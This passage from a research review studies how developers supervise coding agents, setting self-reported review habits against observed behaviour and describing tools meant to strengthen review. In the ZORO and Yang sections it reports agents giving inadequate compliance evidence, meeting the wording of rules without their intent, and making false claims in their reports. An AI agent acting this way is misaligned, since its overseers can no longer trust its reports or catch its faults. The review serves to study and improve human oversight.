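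A team that adopts Monperrus's proposal still needs to know how often faults get past its agents, because the savings depend on that rate being low. If the team reviews only the changes an agent flags, it will learn little about faults in the rest. It could find out by closely reviewing a few unflagged changes chosen at random, and by tracing faults that reach customers back to the changes that caused them.

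## What developers say they check, compared with what they do

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in August and September 2026, and 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code, and 50% agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

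These answers don't necessarily conflict. A developer can review nearly all code carefully and still accept one file they don't understand. The 52% and the 50% could also be almost entirely different people.

When asked how they reviewed the code, 63% of developers said they compared it with the requirements, 56% said they inspected diffs, 38% said they relied on automated tests and 21% said they relied on another developer. For pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code, 57% said they paid more attention to whether the change was needlessly large or complex, and 7% said they reviewed them in roughly the same way as other pull requests.

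### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues also asked how often people approved agent actions without close review. The question covered seven types of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. Of the 105 careful code reviewers, 61% said they often did this for at least one type, compared with 67% of the other 97 developers.

The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.383), but the survey was too small to rule out a real difference. If the figure for the other developers is right, the confidence interval puts the figure for the careful reviewers between about 45% and 74%. Developers who read code carefully might therefore be considerably more careful about actions than the others, or slightly less careful.

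People who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, and the link remained.

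The 61% figure is less worrying than it sounds because it counts anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action. For any single type, 21% to 36% of all respondents did so. Approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can also be sensible. Both halves of the comparison are self-reported, so it shows that people describe different habits for code and for actions, but not that they fail to do what they say.

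### Surveys by companies that sell checking tools

Two widely quoted surveys have commercial sponsors. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is based on an October 2025 survey of 1,149 people who had used AI at work. Of these, 96% said they don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it.

Both figures depend on a strict cutoff. The 96% includes everyone who did not "completely agree" that they trusted the code, even those who somewhat agreed. The 48% includes only those who "completely" agreed that they always checked it. Another 27% somewhat agreed, which brings the total to a much less alarming 75%. The survey also let respondents decide what "check" meant, so running the program once could count.

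Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool for checking code, so it benefits if companies believe that developers aren't checking enough. In its summary of the survey, Sonar says that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. That doesn't show that the tool prevents outages, since companies that buy such tools may be more careful anyway.

The other survey, by the engineering publication LeadDev, had 377 respondents in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. But 82% said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

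In the same survey, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents reported both widespread manual review and an incomplete understanding of the code.

### What interviews and observation add

Surveys can't show what a developer means by "review". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents for work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found four shortcuts that some developers took: treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd, and trusting the agent when they didn't know the technology.

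One developer described reviewing a diff file by file, as they would a colleague's code, but said test results were easier to review than the code. This developer could truthfully report reading diffs in one survey and relying on tests in another. A second developer imagined treating the code as a black box, provided that people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests covered everything the product needed to do.

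How much developers checked also depended on the work. One developer said of serious software that was part of a larger system, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers who do both kinds of work have to average over them when they answer a survey question about how carefully they usually review.

Developers who truthfully say they read all the code may still be unable to judge it. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," they said, but admitted they couldn't judge Go code.

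For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents on their own tasks for 45 minutes each. Nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three didn't necessarily read the code but watched the agent's decisions and the program's output, and two of them stopped the agent from installing extra software packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

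All three developers who didn't necessarily read the code were working on unfamiliar kinds of task. Together with the Go example, this suggests that developers may read an agent's code least closely when they know least about the subject, though the evidence comes from a handful of people.

Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals control agents rather than trusting them blindly. That fits what they observed, but controlling an agent is different from reading its code closely. The developers planned the work, gave detailed instructions and usually let the agent take only a step or two per prompt, so they also had little code to read at a time. Review is harder for someone who hands over a whole feature and returns to a 600-line diff.

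### Who bears the cost of review

Reviewers also say they protect themselves from work that the author should have done. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more answers from what appears to be the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, in which reviewers trusted AI-authored changes less than human ones.

Before starting a detailed review of an AI-authored pull request, 66.5% of respondents required it to pass its automated tests and 56.9% wanted a clear description. Only 19.2% applied the same entry criteria regardless of who wrote the code. If the description was vague and generic, 64.9% of respondents were more likely to postpone or skip the review. The researchers argue that reviewers have to supply any explanation, evidence or sensible division of the work that the author leaves out.

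Passing tests weren't enough for most kinds of change. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept changes that had passed without asking for more explanation:

| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-authored | Likely to accept if AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Extra tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

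This does not necessarily contradict the developers who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they relied on tests, because those developers were checking work they had requested themselves and already knew what it was for. A reviewer who receives somebody else's AI-authored change may not know its purpose.

### Why the answers are hard to compare

Similar questions can produce very different figures:

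| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LeadDev, reported by Kerner | Developers manually review most or all AI code before merging | 82% |
| Wu and colleagues | Carefully reviewing most or all agent-generated code | 52% |
| Sonar | Always checking AI code before committing it ("completely agree") | 48% |

The word "carefully" probably lowers Wu and colleagues' figure, and "always" probably lowers Sonar's. LeadDev's respondents included engineering leaders, who may have described their team's policy rather than what developers do when they are busy. The samples also differ, so wording may not explain all of the difference between the figures.

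Wu and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they asked the same 90 developers two questions. 32% mentioned limits such as restricted permissions when asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Part of this drop may be because the second question asked for only one improvement.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues always asked about human-authored changes first, which can also affect the answers, and their question about AI-authored changes specifically mentioned additional *human* explanation. They therefore treat the differences in willingness as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship.

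People also tend to give answers that make them look good (social desirability bias). Checking code is part of a developer's job, so this bias should lead developers to overstate how carefully they review it and to underreport carelessness. More than half of Wu's respondents may sometimes approve code they don't fully understand. Making a survey anonymous reduces the bias but can't remove it. Observation has a similar problem, since few people would accept code without reading it while a researcher watched over Zoom.

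Self-selection is harder to correct for, because it could bias the results in either direction. Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers and also emailed a survey to 4,141 GitHub users connected with AI-related projects. They received 249 responses and analysed 99. These enthusiasts may trust agents more than other developers do, or may have learned from experience where agents go wrong. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users, so they missed anyone who gave up on agents because checking the code was too tedious. People willing to spend 20 to 30 minutes answering questions about supervision may also be unusually conscientious.

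### Stated and observed practice side by side

The best evidence comes from studies that both questioned and observed the same people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer with it.

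Huang and colleagues report that 75% of developers in the same trial said they read every line of AI-generated code. Screen recordings show that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, which doesn't disprove their claim. The usable recordings averaged a little over an hour, so 9% is roughly six minutes, enough to read about 60 lines at ten lines a minute. Developers may also have read some of the code while testing or debugging, which the researchers labelled separately. Testing the claim would require knowing how many lines the AI wrote in each task.

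Observations of a whole company can show whether the pressure that developers describe is real, although they can't be matched to survey answers in this way. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later the company had nearly met the goal, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews covered more of the changes than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting.

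This supports the complaint that human review can't keep up, but it doesn't show that reviewers had stopped reading. The company's rates of reverts and post-merge fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the code was good enough to need fewer comments, or the automated reviewers caught what people missed.

The table pairs what developers say with the nearest thing that researchers have observed, including some results from earlier sections.

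| What developers say | Nearest observed measure | Same people? |
|---|---|---|
| AI made them 20% faster (Becker and colleagues) | They took 19% longer | Yes |
| 75% read every line of AI code (the same trial) | 9% of time went on reviewing and cleaning up AI output | Yes, but recordings cover only some tasks |
| 20 of 32 said an AI label didn't change their approach or criteria (Khojah and colleagues) | Across all 32, gaze rested about 39% longer on labelled code | Yes |
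| 52% carefully review most or all agent code (Wu and colleagues) | 9 of 13 reviewed every change while researchers watched (Huang and colleagues) | No |
| 82% say developers manually review most or all AI code (LeadDev) | About 88% of agents' merged pull requests had some human review in February 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues) | No |
| 7% review pull requests with much AI code roughly like others (Wu and colleagues) | An AI label made no detectable difference to ratings or number of comments (Butler and colleagues) | No |
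| 21% to 36% often approve a given type of action without close review (Wu and colleagues) | 86% of paid testers failed to refuse a dangerous command (Anthropic) | No |
| Fewer would accept AI refactoring than human refactoring without more explanation (Rahman and colleagues) | 41% of agents' refactoring changes skipped review, against 8% to 14% of people's changes of various kinds (Agarwal and colleagues) | No |
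| 69% say line-by-line review can't keep up (Wu and colleagues) | Load per reviewer doubled at one company (He and colleagues) | No |

Only the first three rows compare what the same people said and did. The first shows a clear gap between belief and behaviour, but it concerns speed, not review. The second does not establish whether there is a gap. In the third, developers spent more time on the labelled code than some of their answers suggested, so self-reports don't always exaggerate care.

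The other six rows compare what one group of people says with what another group does, and the results are mixed. The figures for human review are close, and the rise in reviewers' workload fits what developers say. The widest apparent gap is in approving agents' actions, but the observed figure comes from paid testers in a test environment. In the refactoring row, the reviewers who say they want more explanation may not work on the projects that let agents' changes skip review, so the figures may not contradict each other as they seem to.

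It is well established that developers can misjudge their own work with AI, and many admit to approving code they don't fully understand. The stronger claim that developers skim agents' code while saying they review it carefully is inferred from different samples. No study described here asked developers how closely they had read a particular agent-written change and then checked their answers against a record of what they had opened.

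## Experiments that try to deepen review

Researchers have tried to deepen review by helping developers understand the code, giving them evidence about what the agent did, directing their attention, or changing how they reach a decision. Trials with current coding agents have mostly measured understanding, speed or trust, not how many faults developers catch. The clearest improvement in fault-finding comes from an experiment on code that didn't involve an agent.

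### A map of the agent's changes

In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave developers a live map of a project next to the agent's chat window. Boxes stand for what the software does, arrows show how the parts work together, and the map highlights the parts the agent has just changed. For the online shop, it might show "Pricing" feeding into "Checkout" and highlight "Pricing" after the agent adds vouchers. A developer could then see that the change might also affect the checkout.

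Sixteen developers used the same agent to make three successive changes to an open-source Python program, with 15 minutes for each. Eight had the map and eight had only the chat. Everyone passed all the tests, but neither group understood the resulting code well. The median score on questions about the features they had just built was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it.

The two groups did seem to know different things. As a group, map users earned more points for explaining how parts of the program related to each other (37 against 27) and fewer for saying where something was in the code (7 against 17). With eight people per group, these differences could be due to chance. Participants could also consult the map during the test, so some may have read the relationships off it.

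The clearest difference was in speed. Developers without the map took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it took 0.4 minutes longer. These times ran until the agent's code passed the tests, so they don't show that map users reviewed the code faster or better. Map users also trusted the agent slightly less, but nobody checked whether it deserved less trust.

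Developers didn't always use the map to review changes. After 19 of the requests, it showed which parts had changed, but developers looked into an affected part before their next request in only nine of those cases. All eight developers admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

A map could also help a colleague who sees only the pull request. *CG-Diff* (2026) arranges a diff by which functions call which, and seven developers compared it with GitHub's usual view. The researchers told them they were studying how developers made sense of a change, not how many problems they found. This is reasonable for improving a design, but it can't show whether reviewers would catch more faults with the map.

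### Live values and clearer code

Developers can also learn what code does by watching it run. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Ferdowsi and colleagues, who found that stopping to run AI-generated code disrupted people's work too much for them to check it properly. Continuously showing them the program's values as they edited reduced the problem. Such a display would expose the voucher bug only if the developer thought to try an expired voucher.

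According to Yang and colleagues, one participant in Ferdowsi's study relied on a comment describing behaviour that the code didn't have. Developers can catch a false comment with a live display, but they still have to compare it with the display.

Elfares, Çalikli and Khamis (2025), in *GazeCopilot*, tried making the code itself easier to read. Their system tracked participants' eyes as they read messy Java code, then prompted Copilot to improve the code based on any signs of difficulty, such as long fixations. For comparison, participants also wrote their own prompts for one piece of code and used a fixed prompt for another, which described a reader showing every sign of difficulty the system could detect.

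The 25 participants answered two questions about each piece of code before and after Copilot rewrote it. Their scores out of 2 rose by an average of 0.56 with their own prompts, 1.32 with the fixed prompt and 1.44 with the prompt based on their gaze. They also understood the code faster with the gaze-based prompt than with their own. But the fixed prompt raised scores almost as much as the gaze-based one, so much of the benefit may have come from a better-worded request rather than the eye tracking.

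None of this shows that people found more faults, and rewriting an agent's change produces another change that somebody has to check.

### Questions before acceptance

A team could require developers to answer questions about a change before they accept it. Language models can write such questions fairly reliably. In *VibeJam* (2026), a model wrote 27 questions about websites that people had built with an agent, and the researchers found no factual errors in them. Balepur and colleagues checked their automatically generated questions about which names and snippets were in each student's code, and at least 98% passed.

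*VibeJam* questioned participants after they had submitted their work. They scored 87.5% on which features the website had and 62.5% on which JavaScript functions its code contained, where guessing would give 50%. A developer could answer either kind of question by searching the code, without understanding it. A question about behaviour, such as what a customer with an expired voucher pays, would be a better test before approval, because the right answer should make the reviewer ask whether the shop wants that.

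No trial described here made acceptance depend on the answers. If one did, a developer in a hurry could get the answers from another agent, and the requirement would then fail to test human understanding.

### Proof that the agent followed the rules

Many developers give their agent a file of rules, such as "never access the database directly from the frontend", but can't easily tell whether the agent follows them. ZORO attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. For rules the developer marks as strict, the agent must submit evidence, such as the relevant code, before it can move on. For some of these rules, it must also run tests. The developer can inspect the evidence and refine any rule that proves too vague.

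Ma and colleagues first tested the agent alone, on nine programming tasks under four set-ups. Two software engineers judged that the agent followed 51% of the rules with an ordinary rules file and 80% with ZORO's full checks. Compliance rose most, from 35% to 87%, for rules about how to work, such as asking before a destructive action. ZORO used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), which made the agent considerably more expensive to run.

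Twelve experienced developers then used ZORO on two tasks each. Nine at first doubted that agents would follow their rules but grew more confident as they saw the evidence, and participants said they supervised less. One said that with such proof, "you don't have to look inside the codebase and check each output". The study had no comparison group and did not measure which faults the developers missed.

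Less supervision could be a gain, because the agent breaks fewer rules in the first place. Suppose that 100 rules apply and that the rates from the first test hold. The agent breaks 49 rules without ZORO and 20 with it. How many violations remain depends on how many the developer would catch:

```
without ZORO, developer catches 40%:    49 × 0.6 = 29 remain
without ZORO, developer catches 80%:    49 × 0.2 = 10 remain
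with ZORO, developer checks nothing:               20 remain
with ZORO, developer catches 80%:       20 × 0.2 = 4 remain
```

Developers who would have caught fewer than about 59% of the violations end up with fewer violations in their code if they use ZORO, even if they stop checking altogether. More careful developers end up with more violations if they stop checking, and with the fewest if they use ZORO and keep checking. This comparison treats all violations as equally serious, but breaking a rule about button colours is less serious than exposing customers' data.

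The 20 remaining violations also show that the evidence can be misleading. In that test, the agent had to prove compliance with every rule before finishing a step, yet the engineers still judged one rule in five broken, so some of its proofs must have been inadequate. Ma and colleagues say that the agent often satisfied the wording of a vague rule without doing what the developer wanted, and they warn that trusting the evidence too much can give people false confidence.

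Rules also cover only the problems that somebody has thought of. A rule requiring a test for expired vouchers could have prevented the voucher bug, but the shop had no rule about foreign deliveries. Reduced supervision is most useful if developers spend the time they save on faults that no rule covers, but the study didn't track how they spent it.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

One sentence of instruction can make a large difference to a review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. The change had two security flaws: it wrote users' passwords to an error log in plain text, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

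The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group got no special instruction, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Two of those three also got a checklist, either a general one of 22 items or a seven-item version tailored to the change.

| Group | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
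| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

With the instruction alone, the share of the two flaws that people found rose from 12% to 54%, which is about four and a half times as high. That is a far larger effect than any other in these trials. Braz and colleagues report that people with the instruction were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds.

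The instruction may have improved results partly by making reviewers more willing to object, which the experiment couldn't rule out because it included no clean version of the code. It also wasn't designed to show whether people who looked for security flaws took longer or missed other bugs. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, a comment pointing out one bug did not make reviewers overlook other kinds, which gives some reassurance about missed bugs.

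The checklists added no detectable benefit, although even the shorter one covered both flaws. A checklist can remind people to look at something, but they still need to know what is wrong with it. One participant noticed the use of MD5 but thought it was a good choice. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Older results on checklists are mixed too. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) found that reviewers caught about 43% of defects without a checklist and 35% with one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In another experiment, 70 developers, most of them new to reviewing, reviewed code unaided, with a checklist, or with software that led them through a checklist step by step. The step-by-step version was linked to better results on a small change, and the ordinary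 checklist to better results on one of two large changes. Everyone found few defects, so neither result is strong evidence.

A tool can direct attention more precisely by highlighting the code most likely to be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) with 30 programmers, who had up to ten minutes to correct each of three faulty pieces of code from Codex. One version of the tool highlighted words and symbols the model had given a low probability. Another highlighted likely edits, meaning the words and symbols that other programmers had changed when repairing the same code. A third highlighted nothing. According to Chou and colleagues, highlighting likely edits led to faster and better-targeted corrections, while highlighting low probabilities did not.

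The useful highlights would be hard to reproduce in a real review, because they came from people who had already repaired that exact code. They could also falsely reassure reviewers. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character made the code pass every test provided, but the code still failed in a case the tests didn't cover. The method also highlighted only code that people had changed or removed, so it couldn't have pointed to the missing `return` in the voucher function.

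### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, make people think when they would otherwise just accept the AI's output. In a common form, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Jarmak suggests other forms for code review, such as having reviewers name the failure they expect before they see the test result, or give a reason based on evidence before they accept a risky change.

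Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, in which forcing functions reduced people's overreliance on an AI but did not eliminate it. Explanations did not reduce overreliance. In the code review experiment by Gao and colleagues, inline explanations raised trust. O'Brien and colleagues note that forcing people to engage first takes more effort.

How much extra effort a review tool requires may depend on its design. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A design called Assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Participants thought another design, WhatIf, was more helpful, so a team that chose a tool by asking its developers might pick the less effective one.

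Neither experiment involved reviewing agents' code. A reviewer can't be expected to write a whole feature before looking at the agent's version, but could write down what the feature should do. For the voucher function, that might be "an expired voucher earns no discount". If the reviewer then tries an expired voucher, the bug will be obvious.

Writing down an expectation could also backfire, because a reviewer who reads top-down may take the expiry test as confirmation and stop there. A trial should therefore compare reviewers who only write an expectation with those who must also test it.

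Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, and that adding steps without extending an impossible deadline can leave less time for the changes that matter most. Requiring these steps only for risky changes may make sense.

### What the trials measured

| Remedy | Faults and wrong decisions | Understanding | Trust, effort and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project map (Chou and colleagues) | Not measured | No clear overall difference | Steadier pace, slightly less trust |
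| Gaze-informed rewriting (Elfares and colleagues) | Not measured | Better answers about the code | Faster comprehension |
| Rule checks (Ma and colleagues) | Agent broke fewer rules; developers' ability to catch faults not measured | Not measured | More confidence, less supervision |
| Security instruction (Braz and colleagues) | 54% of flaws found, against 12% | Not measured | Effect on review time not established |
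| Checklist added to the instruction (Braz and colleagues) | No detectable gain | Not measured | Effect on review time not established |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Less overreliance | Not measured | More effort |

The first column matters most to a team that relies on review to catch faults. A remedy that raises trust or saves time may still be worth having, but only if it doesn't make reviewers miss more faults.

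### Proposals that still need a trial

*Habituation at the Gate* recommends that teams rotate reviewers, audit long runs of approvals, and show reviewers their approval rates over time alongside data on later defects, but it tested none of these measures. Wu and colleagues propose that agents confirm what the developer wants before acting, set defaults by risk, show what an action will change, and make mistakes reversible. They leave testing whether this improves approval decisions to future work. Yang and colleagues built a detector for false claims in agents' reports, and the next step is to test whether its warnings help reviewers.

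| Proposal | A trial that could test it | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate reviewers | Randomly assign teams to rotate or keep their reviewers for several months, with occasional seeded defects | Whether fresh eyes make up for less knowledge of the code |
| Audit long runs of approvals | Have a second person review changes from long runs and a random sample of other approvals | Whether the long runs contain more missed faults |
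| Show reviewers their approval trends | Show them to a random half of reviewers | More faults caught without more objections to sound code |
| Preview an agent's actions | Add previews for half of developers, and include a few harmful actions in a test environment | More refusals of harmful actions, but not of harmless ones |
| Warn about false claims | Give reviewers the same agent reports with or without the detector's warnings | Fewer false claims believed, and no loss of attention to claims without a warning |
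| Require answers to questions | Compare questions about behaviour, questions about names, and no questions | Faults caught, and time taken |

Researchers who seed defects in real projects have to make sure the defects never reach customers, and they should tell reviewers in advance that some changes may contain them. The warning will probably make reviewers more careful at first, so the trial should run long enough for the novelty to wear off.

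*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment that could be a model for the shorter trials. Developers will review agent-written changes with the diff alone, with the prompt as well, with a short summary of the reasons for the change, or with the full record of the agent's session. The researchers will measure defects found, false positives, correct acceptance decisions and review time. The experiment would also test whether seeing the prompt helps reviewers notice what is missing, as Letovsky's model suggests it should.

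Trials that compare whole tools could also hide from participants which one is new. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) did this by labeling its own tool and Claude Code "Assistant-1" and "Assistant-2". It also looked at how well developers thought they understood the code and how well they actually understood it.

These trials would need more people than most of those described here. Suppose reviewers normally catch 40% of faults and a remedy raises that to 55%. If each person reviews one faulty change, a trial needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The effect of the security instruction was clear with about 40 people per group only because it was so large. Having each person review several changes would reduce the number of people needed, but reviewers might then start to expect a fault in every change.
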